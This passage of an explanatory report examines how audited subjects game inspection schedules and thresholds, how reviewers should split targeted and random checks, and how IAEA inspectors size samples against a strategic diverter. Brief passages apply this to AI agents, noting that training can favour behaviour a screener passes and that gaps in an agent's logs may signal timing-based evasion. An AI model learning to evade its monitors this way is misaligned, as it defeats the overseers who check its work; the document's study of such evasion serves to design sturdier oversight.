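Subjects can also respond to what reviewers examine. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) studied purchasing by public bodies in Chile in 2011 and 2012. The government wanted officials to hold public auctions where possible instead of giving contracts directly to a supplier. But the national auditor's checklist had 53 checks that applied mainly to auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts, so auctions gave auditors many more chances to find a mistake.

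The auditor chose whom to audit partly by a secret score with cutoffs. Public bodies just above a cutoff were much like those just below it, except that their chance of an audit was 16 to 19 percentage points higher. The bodies just above put a smaller share of their spending through auctions, by 6.9 to 8.9 points, and a larger share through direct contracts, by 6.1 to 7.7 points. Officials justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies, a claim that is hard to check afterwards.

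To find out why, the researchers arranged extra audits of 105 contracts at 18 public bodies, in which the auditors recorded every check. The auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on direct contracts and detected twice as many infractions. Officials had apparently learned from being audited that auctions were riskier for them.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Many bodies above the cutoff were not audited and some below it were, so the effect of an actual audit should be larger than the gap at the cutoff. Scaling up the gap to account for this gives a fall of 38 to 49 points in the use of auctions, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that their data are too weak to support that estimate. The results also apply only to medium-risk bodies near the cutoffs, and the effect had roughly halved by the second year.

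An honest official who occasionally makes mistakes has the same reason to avoid auctions as a corrupt one. A screening office could create a similar problem if its reviewers query every document in a well-documented claim and find little to query in a thin one. Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sampling fewer steps of the longer procedure and looking harder at the reasons officials give for using the shorter one. In a screening scheme, a warning sign is a growing share of the kind of cases that reviewers check least, especially if those cases rely on a justification that is hard to verify.

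### Complying on the days that count

Subjects who know when checks will happen can limit their compliance to those times. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found this in US air quality. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many local monitoring sites measure particle pollution one day in six, and it published the dates a year in advance. A six-day cycle rotates through the days of the week, so it gives a fair sample of the air as long as nobody reacts to the schedule.

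Zou used satellite readings to measure pollution around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual legal standard, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been good. An office that looks only at the average across all subjects can therefore miss a strong response among those with the most to lose.

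Several comparisons support the view that the schedule caused the gap. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or at sites monitoring pollutants that had no legal limit. When 490 of the sites that measured one day in six closed, the gap around them disappeared. Pollution then rose on what would have been monitoring days and changed little on other days. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on test days rather than shifting it to other days.

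The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures particles in the whole column of air, not just at ground level. Its measurements also cannot show who cut back. Local governments probably played some part, since they were 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a monitored day. In these warnings, they ask residents to drive less and use less energy.

Missing readings can also be a sign that subjects are responding to timing. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) test whether monitors tend to shut down on days when local governments themselves have forecast bad air. An office can run a similar test on missing documents, late submissions and gaps in an AI agent's logs.

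In Zou's study, every one-day-in-six site followed a published schedule. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) compared predictable checks with unpredictable ones in a randomised trial. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a widely eaten but critically endangered fish, every September while it reproduces. In September 2015 the researchers assigned 83 of 106 groups of market vendors to government inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of the groups on a consistent schedule and 44 on days that changed from week to week. The fine was $200, about two weeks' earnings for a typical vendor. The researchers then sent undercover shoppers to try to buy hake.

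Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points for predictable ones. The 6.0-point fall is not statistically significant, but the difference between the two schedules is. Vendors who worked at different markets on different days also sold more hake at the markets where they had not seen an inspector. This evidence is weaker because inspectors chose which of a group's markets to visit partly for their own convenience.

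### Learning from past checks

In *Slippery Fish*, vendors also learned how inspectors worked. Some kept the fish out of sight. Others put it on ice and claimed they had bought it before the ban, which made a fine less likely. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were using one of these methods. No vendor used them in markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected area.

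In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, each visit discourages selling by raising the vendor's estimate of the chance of another, but it also shows the vendor where inspectors look, which can make hiding the fish more effective. Hiding can be worthwhile only once the chance that it prevents a fine is greater than its cost as a share of the profit from selling. If hiding costs a tenth of the profit, it has to work more than one time in ten. A vendor who has seen several inspections is more likely to have reached that point.

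This might explain why groups that inspectors visited once a week cut their sales by 16.2 points, while groups visited twice a week cut them by only 7.0. The difference could easily be due to chance, though, and the trial lasted only a month. In the model, more frequent visits deter more in the long run, once vendors have nothing left to learn. The result is a reason to vary how inspectors search, but not a good reason to inspect less often.

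The inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 points. With hidden and supposedly frozen fish included, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. An agency that counted only the fish on display would have overestimated its success.

Subjects also learn from one another. About 4% of vendors in uninspected markets near an inspected area hid or froze their fish. In the Chilean purchasing study, 80% of the officials surveyed said they had learned about audits from other public bodies. An office should therefore consider how many cases a group of subjects can observe together, because a firm that files claims for thousands of clients can learn in a week what would take a single claimant years.

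For an AI agent, training can take the place of this kind of learning. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and a flag stops it from finishing, training will favour behaviour that the screener passes. This could happen even if the agent never reasons about the screener. Developers who use flagged and passed cases in training should check whether violations have become rarer or have only started to score lower on the screener.

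### Subjects who do not adapt

Not every subject adapts. Jensen and colleagues found no bunching at Spar Nord, a Danish bank whose staff review transactions that exceed confidential thresholds. The distribution of transactions also did not change when the bank changed a threshold. Gerardino and colleagues found no bunching around the Chilean auditor's cutoffs. The auditor set the cutoffs only after calculating every score, and public bodies did not know that the scores existed.

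A result like this rules out only responses large enough for the test to detect. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding simulated smurfing to artificial data based on the bank's. When they split 0.5% of transactions, the test detected the smurfing in both data sets, one of 50,000 transactions and one of 250,000. When they split 0.1%, it detected the smurfing only in the larger set. In the running example, violations make up 0.5% of the week's 100,000 cases. If every violator bunched just below the threshold, a test like this would probably detect it, but if only a fifth of them did, the office might need to combine several weeks of data. The test could also miss launderers who stay far below the threshold, because it looks for bunching near it.

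Even a published schedule does not always produce a measurable response. At sites that monitored the air one day in three, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, although there was a response at such sites that were far from any daily monitor. The EPA had estimated that monitoring a site would cost about $21,000 a year on the one-day-in-six schedule and $41,000 on a daily one. More frequent monitoring may therefore remove much of the gaming at less than the cost of daily monitoring.

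Adaptation can also take time. In Chilean purchasing, the shift away from auctions grew over the audit year, whereas fish vendors changed their methods within weeks. A trial that ends after a month can make a screener look more robust than it is, or, if early responses fade, make subjects look more evasive than they will be later.

Secrecy therefore has some value, but it also has drawbacks. Honest subjects cannot correct their mistakes if they do not know the rules, and a leak gives an advantage to whoever hears it first. Some tax authorities publish the cut-offs they use for audits, and DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) report that most of these authorities do so to influence compliance. Publishing a rule is safe if the cheapest way to satisfy it is to comply, or if faking costs more than the violation is worth. In the running example, faking would have to cost more than 0.96 for a violation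 that gains 1. Requiring a bank to confirm an account balance directly might meet this test, but asking the applicant to enter the balance on a form would not.

An office could test whether subjects are responding to the threshold by moving it slightly for a randomly chosen half of them and checking whether their scores shift with it. If the scores don't shift, subjects may not know the threshold or may not be able to change their cases easily. Violators may also already be well below both thresholds, with cases that look clean on every feature the screener scores. In that case, only reviewing a random sample of passed cases will find them.

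## Dividing reviews between the screener's picks and random draws

In the running example, the office uses 1,600 of its 2,000 weekly reviews on flagged cases and 400 on random draws. It could instead review only the 2,000 highest-scoring cases, or ignore the scores and pick all 2,000 at random. Between these extremes, a graded rule gives every case some chance of review, and a higher chance to cases with higher scores. The current split is a crude graded rule, with a 100% chance above the cutoff and a 0.41% chance below it.

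The best choice depends partly on how the violations are distributed by score among the flagged cases. Suppose the higher-scoring half of the 1,600 contains 320 violations and the lower-scoring half 80. A more gradual rule would review all of the top 800, a random half of the next 800, and 800 randomly drawn cases that the screener passed. The last column of the table assumes that all 500 violators have learned to get low scores.

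| Rule | Reviews of high-scoring cases | Random draws | Violations found now | Found if all violators score low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 2,000 | 0 | 400 to 440 | 0 |
| Current split | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 2 |
| More gradual rule | 1,200 | 800 | 361 | 4 |
| Random draws only | 0 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |

The top row gives a range because the number of violations among the 400 cases just below the current cut is uncertain. Violations should be no more common there than among the cases just above the cut, so there should be at most about 40.

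Moving 400 reviews from the lower-scoring flagged cases to random draws means missing about 40 violations a week that reviewers would have caught, and catching about 0.4 that they would have missed. The justification for random draws therefore has to be deterrence, or what they show about the screener's misses. If one missed violation counts the same as 200 reviews, as in the earlier example, the 40 extra misses are equivalent to 8,000 reviews a week. Deterrence alone would make up for that only if the additional draws prevented about 40 violations a week that would otherwise go undetected.

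### Press's square-root rule

Another argument for spreading reviews does not depend on deterrence. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers a search for one wrongdoer in a large population. The searcher knows the prior probability *pᵢ* that each person *i* is the wrongdoer. The search has no memory, like an airport checkpoint that keeps no record of whom it has searched. Each check falls on person *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and these probabilities add up to 1.

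If person *i* is the wrongdoer, the search takes 1/*qᵢ* checks on average to reach them. Averaging over everyone who might be the wrongdoer gives the expected number of checks:

Σ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*

Giving person *i* a slightly larger share of the checks reduces this sum at a rate of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*². At the best allocation this rate must be the same for everyone, because otherwise the searcher could lower the sum by moving checks from one person to another. So *qᵢ* must be proportional to √*pᵢ*. The expected number of checks is then (Σ √*pᵢ*)².

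If 100 people each have a prior of 0.005 and another 10,000 each have a prior of 0.00005, the wrongdoer is equally likely to be in either group.

| Rule | Share of checks on the 100 | Expected checks if the wrongdoer is one of the 100 | Expected checks if one of the 10,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Proportional to the prior | 50% | 200 | 20,000 | 10,100 |
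| Square root of the prior | 9% | 1,100 | 11,000 | 6,050 |

Checking people in proportion to their priors is no better than ignoring the priors. The searcher finds a high-prior wrongdoer quickly, but otherwise keeps checking the same innocent people. On average, the searcher checks each of the 100 about 50 times before the search ends, compared with five or six times under the square-root rule.

Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* derives the best share of checks for each person when reviewers can fail to recognise the wrongdoer. That share is proportional to the square root of the ratio of *pᵢ* to the recognition rate, so people whose violations are harder to recognise should get more checks.

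The square-root rule is useful in fewer situations than its simplicity suggests. A searcher who keeps records can work down the list from the highest prior and never check anyone twice. In the example, that takes about 2,580 checks on average, less than half as many as the square-root rule requires. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, also objects that the number of checks until detection is the wrong thing to minimise when the wrongdoer needs only one success, as with a bomber who gets past the checkpoint and will not come back for another search.

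Meng's example has 880 people, one of them a terrorist, and enough staff to check 220. Forty people have a prior of 1 in 100, 200 have a prior of 1 in 400, and the other 640 have a prior of 1 in 6,400. Checking the highest priors first leaves a 15% chance that the terrorist escapes, compared with 33.75% under the square-root rule and 75% under uniform checking. As the number of repeated searches grows, the rule that minimises the chance of escape approaches uniform checking.

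A refund claim is closer to Meng's case, since the office usually pays it once and doesn't look at it again. Press's case is a better fit for a subject who files every week, because a violation that escapes one review may recur in a later filing and be reviewed then.

Both analyses treat the priors as fixed, so Press's target does not adapt. A smuggling ring that knows the priors can recruit a courier from the 10,000. The square-root rule then needs 11,000 checks on average instead of 6,050, which is worse than uniform checking. Proportional checking needs 20,000. Meng notes that terrorists may game any non-uniform strategy, but does not model this.

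### Setting rates by what a false claim is worth

For adaptive subjects, the office has to consider what each violation is worth to someone who knows the policy. With the screener's picks, reviewers now catch 80% of the usual violations and would catch 72% under the more gradual rule, both far above the 10% needed to deter them. The random draws deter much less. Doubling them to 800 raises the detection floor from 0.41% to 0.81%. With a loss of 9 for getting caught, that deters never-flagged violations worth up to about 0.07, compared with 0.04 before. Even if all 2,000 reviews were random, the limit would be only about 0.18.

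The random draws can deter more violations if the office concentrates them on fewer cases. If only 4,000 of the passed cases are large enough for a violation to gain 1, 400 draws would review 10% of them, which is enough to deter that violation without extra reviews. This works only if subjects cannot leave the group and keep the gain. Grouping cases by payment meets this condition because a subject who claims less receives less. But the other 94,400 passed cases would then have no chance of review, so the office should reserve some draws for them.

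Das and colleagues work out how rates should vary with the payment. In their model, a false claim brings in *pay*, and an audit always exposes it and costs the claimant *pen*, which has to be at least as large as the payment. To hold the average value of a false claim at *u*, the agency must audit it with probability

(*pay* − *u*)/*pen*

If *u* is zero, this is the deterrence threshold, because *pen* corresponds to *g* + *L*.

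Suppose an applicant is entitled to 50 but could falsely claim 100, 200 or 400, and the penalty is 1,000. Setting *u* at 50 gives audit rates of 5%, 15% and 35%. Each lie is then worth 50 on average, the same as the truth. If the agency lowered one of the rates, all liars would switch to that claim. Raising only one rate would achieve nothing, because the other lies would still be worth 50.

The agency can also tolerate some lying. Applicants lie if their honest payment is below *u* and tell the truth if it is above. Raising *u* to 100 would lower the rates to 0%, 10% and 30%, but applicants entitled to 50 would make false claims. This can be the better policy when audits are expensive. In one simulation, where most applicants qualify for the highest payment, the agency does best to let everyone claim it.

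At exactly the calculated rates, applicants are indifferent between honest and false claims, as subjects are at the deterrence threshold. Das and colleagues assume that applicants then do whatever is worst for the agency, and look for the policy with the best guaranteed result. One of their examples has two equally large groups, entitled to 1 and 2, and a penalty of 4 for falsely claiming 2. The critical audit rate is (2 − 1)/4, or 25%. At exactly 25%, the agency's payoff could be as low as 0.25, but just above 25% it is almost 1.875. There is no best rate, because the agency could always move slightly closer to 25% and do better, but their algorithm gets as close as desired to the best guaranteed payoff. As with Maschler's announced rate, an office should go slightly above the calculated figure.

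A small margin also lets the agency choose which lie people tell. If it audits every false claim except the least damaging one slightly more than necessary, any remaining liars will make that one.

### Should the rates respond to the week's cases?

Das and colleagues prove that, when an agency pays for each audit and has no fixed limit on audits, shifting them towards a kind of claim that suddenly becomes common has no advantage over the best fixed rates. The proof assumes that no single applicant can affect the overall pattern of claims. Applicants then respond only to the resulting audit rates, so any pattern of claims that can persist under an adaptive policy can also persist under fixed rates. The proof also assumes that penalties rise no faster, proportionally, than payments. A penalty equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed sum meets this condition. Under this condition, the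 agency does best when all the liars make the same false claim, and fixed rates with a small margin can bring that about.

The assumption about small applicants does not hold for a tax preparer who files for thousands of clients, because one decision by the preparer can change the pattern. An office that deals with such preparers may have good reason to respond to what it sees.

When the number of audits is fixed, each liar is less likely to be audited as more people lie. In the example with payments of 100, 200 and 400, suppose everyone claims 400 and the agency can audit no more than 20% of applicants. With a penalty of 1,000, lying is worth at least 400 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 on average. A smaller claim pays at most 200, so nobody gains by switching, and universal lying is stable however the agency allocates its audits. With 100,000 applicants, the agency would need more than 20,000 audits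 to rule this out. If it could do only 2,000, it would need a penalty above 10,000.

Das and colleagues also describe a simple way to use a fixed audit budget to minimize the gain from the most profitable lie. The agency starts with the most valuable claim and raises its audit rate until lying about it is worth no more than lying about the next most valuable claim. It then raises both rates together, adds the next claim when their values meet, and continues until the audits run out.

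For example, suppose an agency with 500 audits receives 1,000 claims for 400, 3,000 for 200 and 6,000 for 100, and the penalty is 1,000. The first 200 audits go to claims for 400 and reduce the value of a false one to 200. The other 300 are split between claims for 400 and claims for 200, and reduce the value of a false claim of either size to 125. The agency ends up auditing 27.5% of claims for 400, 7.5% of claims for 200 and none of the claims for 100. Auditing 5% of all claims at random would have left a false claim for 400 worth 350.

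These calculations leave out the screener and assume that audits never miss a lie. An office can adjust for both. If deterring a violation takes a detection probability of *t*, the screener flags it with probability *s*, and reviewers recognise it with probability *d*, the random review rate has to be

*r* = (*t*/*d* − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

If deterring a false claim requires detecting it 15% of the time and the screener flags it 5% of the time, the random review rate needs to be 10.5% when reviewers recognise every violation and 14.5% when they recognise 80%. A negative result means that the screener already deters the violation without random draws. *s* must be the flag probability for the violation that a strategic subject would choose. An office that instead uses its average flag probability of 80% will wrongly conclude that it needs no random draws.

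### Queues of security alerts

Some review teams work through a queue in order of priority instead of setting a review rate for each kind of case. Computer security analysts, for example, face far more alerts than they can investigate, most of them false. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) and *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) both model the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game against an attacker. An attacker who knows the order of the queue can choose an attack whose alerts analysts rarely reach.

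Analysts should sometimes change the order in which they investigate alerts, because an attacker can exploit a fixed order. Suppose a team receives 100 serious alerts and 300 minor ones a day and can investigate 100 of them. An undetected attack does 2 units of damage if it triggers a serious alert and 1 if it triggers a minor one. If analysts always start with the serious alerts, they never reach the minor ones, so the attacker chooses a minor attack and does 1 unit of damage. If they pick alerts at random, they investigate 25% of each type, and a serious attack does 1.5 units of damage on average, which is worse than under the fixed order.

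The best policy is to choose the order at random each day, starting with the serious alerts with probability 4/7 and the minor ones with probability 3/7. Analysts then catch 57% of serious attacks and 14% of minor ones. Either attack does about 0.86 damage on average, so the attacker gains nothing by switching, which is also the aim of the audit rates.

With many alert types, there are too many possible orders to compare one by one, and the number of false alerts varies from day to day. Finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, although practical algorithms exist. A screening office with a few alert types can do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

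### Which features should reviewers verify?

Reviewers also have to decide what to check within a case. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study this for a lender that can verify some of the features in an application. As in the loan example above, an applicant stops faking a feature when the expected penalty reaches the saving from faking it. That saving differs between applicants, so each increase in the verification rate deters only some of them.

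When each applicant has only one feature worth faking, the lender can compare features directly and should spend the next check where it will stop the most faking for its cost. That may not be the feature people fake most. If everyone who fakes income saves so much that a slightly higher verification rate would not stop them, the check does more good elsewhere. Some faking usually remains at the best allocation, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that this does not mean the audits have failed.

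The problem becomes much harder when applicants can switch which feature they misreport. If the lender verifies only income, someone who can fake either income or assets will fake assets instead. To deter them, the lender must verify both often enough, so the value of checking one feature depends on which others the lender checks.

If there is also a hard cap on inspections, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the problem is as hard as densest-*k*-subgraph, a well-known problem in computer science. Each feature can be drawn as a dot, and each applicant as a line joining the two features they could fake. The lender can verify only *k* features and wants to choose the *k* dots with the most lines between them. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of this quickly. Choosing three features from six gives 20 combinations to try, while choosing 20 from 60 gives more than four quadrillion.

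The difficulty goes away if the lender pays for each inspection instead of facing a fixed cap. An office with a fixed number of reviewers can approximate this by putting a price on reviewer time, solving the easier problem, and adjusting the price until the solution fits the available hours. The result may not be the best possible, but the office's estimates of who can fake what will probably introduce more error.

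### Evidence for targeting

The best field evidence against moving reviews to random draws comes from factory inspections in Gujarat, India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator that doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing the plants itself. Compliance in the treatment group rose only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator targeted.

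Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator picks plants and used the experiment to estimate it. They found that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator achieved this with poor information about which plants were polluting, so a targeting signal does not have to be very accurate to outperform random selection.

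The factor of three comes from the model. The weak effect of extra random inspections comes directly from the experiment and is consistent with the running example, where doubling the random draws still leaves the detection floor far below the threshold. Targeting is harder to justify if subjects can disguise themselves, because a plant that could make itself look clean to the regulator would go from ten inspections a year to less than one.

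Random inspections have done better in US workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), measured the effect of inspections that OSHA had assigned at random. They led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the following five years. The researchers estimate that OSHA could have prevented 66% more injuries at inspected workplaces, at no extra cost, by choosing those where an inspection would help most.

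This differs from the usual practice of ranking cases by how likely they are to be violations. Reviewing a likely violation does little good if the violation is trivial or the subject will not change. The random inspections also made the estimate possible, because they showed what inspections achieve at workplaces the agency might not have chosen.

### The burden on honest subjects

Most reviews in the running example are of people who have done nothing wrong. Reviewers open about 1,600 clean cases a week under the current split, and would open about 1,990 if they drew every case at random. Random draws therefore increase the total burden on honest people but spread it evenly among them.

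A screener can concentrate false alarms on one group without using group membership. Suppose a group files 5% of the clean cases but receives 20% of the false alarms. Each of its clean cases then has a 4.8% chance of being flagged, compared with 1.0% for everyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1.2%, so the office would not notice the difference unless it looked at the groups separately.

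*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is indirect because the IRS does not record taxpayers' race. A news report in the University of Chicago Law School's *Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Conduct Study Finding Algorithmic Discrimination* adds that there is no evidence that Black taxpayers evade tax more.

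Much of the gap arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers that is paid even to those who owe no tax. Elzayn and colleagues attribute it largely to a policy of looking for overclaimed credits ahead of other kinds of underpayment. If the IRS selected the same number of claimants by the total tax they had underreported, the audits would both detect more noncompliance and include a smaller share of Black taxpayers. Each audit would cost more, because more would involve business income and fewer would involve whether a child qualifies as a dependant. An agency that judged its auditors by the number of audits completed would therefore have had a reason to keep the old target.

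The burden also limits how much auditing is worthwhile. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, audits sometimes accuse honest applicants. Welfare rises with auditing until there is just enough to deter faking, then falls, because further audits produce more false accusations without changing anyone's behaviour. In the loan example, a 20% detection rate is enough to stop applicants from overstating assets. Suppose the lender reaches that rate by checking 20% of applications, and 2% of checks on honest applicants lead to a false accusation. Four of every 1,000 honest applicants would then be falsely accused. Checking 40% would raise that to eight without deterring anyone else.

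Agencies and firms have reasons to go past that point or to choose the wrong mix of checks and penalties. In the simulations by Das and colleagues, an agency that maximises its own payoff audits more than one that maximises the welfare of everyone involved. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers few checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and milder penalties. Both mixes deter faking equally well, so to choose between them an office has to count how many honest people it accuses and how much each accusation harms them.

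## Sizing the random sample with the methods of nuclear safeguards

With 400 random draws a week, the office has a 0.41% chance of finding a particular violation that the screener never flags. It has a much better chance of detecting that there are many such violations, because it needs to draw only one of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same principle to check that states are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and fuel plants to weapons. Its inspectors measure a random sample large enough to make a serious diversion hard to hide.

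### The inspection goal

The IAEA starts by deciding how much missing material it must be able to detect, an amount it calls a significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacturing. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which is further from being usable in a weapon.

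The required detection probability also depends on the material. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training guide, gives 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and 50% for low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium. For checks on the seals of containers holding the less sensitive materials, it gives 20%.

Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, one to three months if it started with spent fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. Inspections typically take place every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The schedule has to account for both a state that takes a significant quantity all at once and one that takes a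 little at a time.

### How many items to check

Inspectors first sort the items into strata, which are groups with similar physical and chemical characteristics. Take a stratum of *N* items that each contain the same amount of material, *x*. A diverter who wants a significant quantity (SQ) has to empty at least

*D* = SQ/*x*, rounded up

items. The plan assumes that the diverter empties as few items as possible, since this leaves the fewest for an inspector to find.

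If the inspector checks *n* items at random, each emptied item has a probability of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. The probability that all *D* stay out is therefore about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting this equal to *β*, the accepted chance of missing everything, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up

Geist applies this to a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity is 75 kg, and 75/5.2 is 14.4, so a diverter would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. For a detection probability of 50%, the formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/15)), or 4.5, so the inspector picks five assemblies at random and checks that they contain nuclear material. The inspector also counts all 100 assemblies.

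The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it ignores that an inspector never picks the same item twice. Five checks actually detect the diversion 56% of the time. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method requires at most three fewer checks than the formula in all cases relevant to safeguards. For 90% detection in Geist's example, the formula gives 15 checks and the exact method gives 14.

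Each additional check raises the detection probability by less than the one before. In the same example, the probability is 56% after five checks, 82% after ten and 93% after 15. This is one reason to accept 90% rather than aim for certainty, which would take 86 checks.

When *D* is large, the formula is close to (*N*/*D*) × ln(1/*β*), or about 2.3 × *N*/*D* for 90% detection. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) treats inspection as a game in which the diverter chooses the items hardest to detect and the inspector plans for that choice. The resulting sample sizes are nearly the same: in one stratum of 12,000 items, the usual formula gives 470 checks and the game-based calculation gives 479. The sample size therefore does not depend on keeping the plan secret, as long as the diverter cannot tell which items the inspector will pick.

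### A few large thefts or many small ones

So far we have assumed that checking an altered item always reveals the alteration. A diverter can try to avoid detection by taking a little material from each of many items. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the material is missing, from partial defects, where some fraction is missing, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. A quick test for the presence of nuclear material is enough to detect a gross defect. Detecting a partial defect requires a measurement accurate to about 10%, and detecting a bias defect requires laboratory analysis accurate to about 1%.

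Inspectors need fewer of the precise checks, because a diverter who takes less from each item has to alter more items. In the stratum of 12,000, the 470 quick checks give a 95% chance of detecting a diverter who empties 75 items. If the quick check detects only thefts of more than a fifth of an item's contents, the diverter can evade it by taking slightly less, but must then alter 375 items. By the IAEA manual's calculation, 96 checks with a more precise method are enough to detect this with the same probability. Inspectors therefore mix methods. In another of Geist's examples, with 200 items and a goal of a 50% chance of detection, they make six quick checks, three with a more accurate method and one laboratory analysis.

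*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) works through the diverter's choice for a pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies. Each assembly has 96 pins, the thin rods that hold the fuel, and contains 2 kg of plutonium, so a significant quantity (8 kg) is 384 pins. The fastest instrument takes about three seconds per assembly but detects a theft only if every pin is gone. A second takes a minute or two and detects a theft when about 30% of the pins are missing. The most precise takes seven minutes and detects a single missing pin.

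The table shows the detection probability when inspectors check 10 assemblies with the fastest instrument, 65 with the second and 25 with the most precise.

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies altered | Checks that would notice | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 17% |
| All 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

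The diverter does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just below the second instrument's detection threshold. A diverter who knows the instruments will choose that row, so the plan's detection probability is 13%. Averaging the five rows would give 37%, which overstates the chance of catching such a diverter.

Raising the worst-case chance of detection to 90% would take 379 of the most precise checks, 543 of the second kind and 172 of the fastest, or about 53 hours of measurement, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also consider a smaller pond of richer assemblies, where inspectors can make only 20 of the most precise checks but can check all the remaining assemblies with the fastest instrument. The chance of detection there is only about 3%, because the diverter can take enough pins from three assemblies while leaving some in each. An automated screener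 also checks every case and has the same weakness.

The calculations above assume that the diverter takes the same number of pins from every altered assembly. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, simulated a diverter who takes 4 pins from 21 assemblies and 30 pins from another 10. A plan designed for 50% detection caught this diverter about 91% of the time, so unequal thefts were a poor strategy for the diverter here. This one example doesn't show that equal thefts are always the worst case, and *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* reports "significant complexity" in how well checks for partial defects work when thefts are unequal.

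Krieger and colleagues had concluded that using the second instrument before the most precise one would lower detection in this example from 91% to 85%. In their simulation, Joyce and colleagues got 91% in either order. They traced the difference to an error in the earlier formula and proved that the order never matters. A screening office can test its plan the same way by marking some passed cases as imaginary violations, repeating the random draw thousands of times on a computer, and counting how often the draw includes at least one of them.

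### When items differ in size

The sample-size formula uses the average amount per item, as if every item in a stratum held the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the amounts generally differ to some extent. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, point out that when items vary, the number of items a diverter must empty is uncertain, and so is the sample size needed to detect the theft.

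Suppose we change Geist's example so that five of the 100 assemblies contain 15 kg each and the other 95 contain about 4.7 kg. The average is still 5.2 kg, so the formula still gives *D* = 15 and five checks. But a diverter can now get 75 kg by emptying the five large assemblies, and five random checks would have only a 23% chance of detecting this.

The inspector can fix this without extra checks by putting the large assemblies in their own stratum, then checking one of them and four of the others. A diverter who takes only large assemblies needs all five to collect 75 kg, so the inspector is certain to find the checked one missing. Any other way of collecting 75 kg has at least a 55% chance of detection.

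The IAEA manual shows that when each stratum is sampled separately, a diverter does not gain by taking a little from each. If the inspector sizes the sample in every stratum to detect the loss of the full significant quantity, then taking half that amount from one stratum goes undetected with a probability of about √*β*. Taking half from each of two strata goes undetected with a probability of about √*β* × √*β* = *β*, the same as for taking the full amount from one. In the manual's example of a fuel plant with seven strata and *β* set at 5%, three ways of splitting the theft each had between a 4% and a 5% chance of success.

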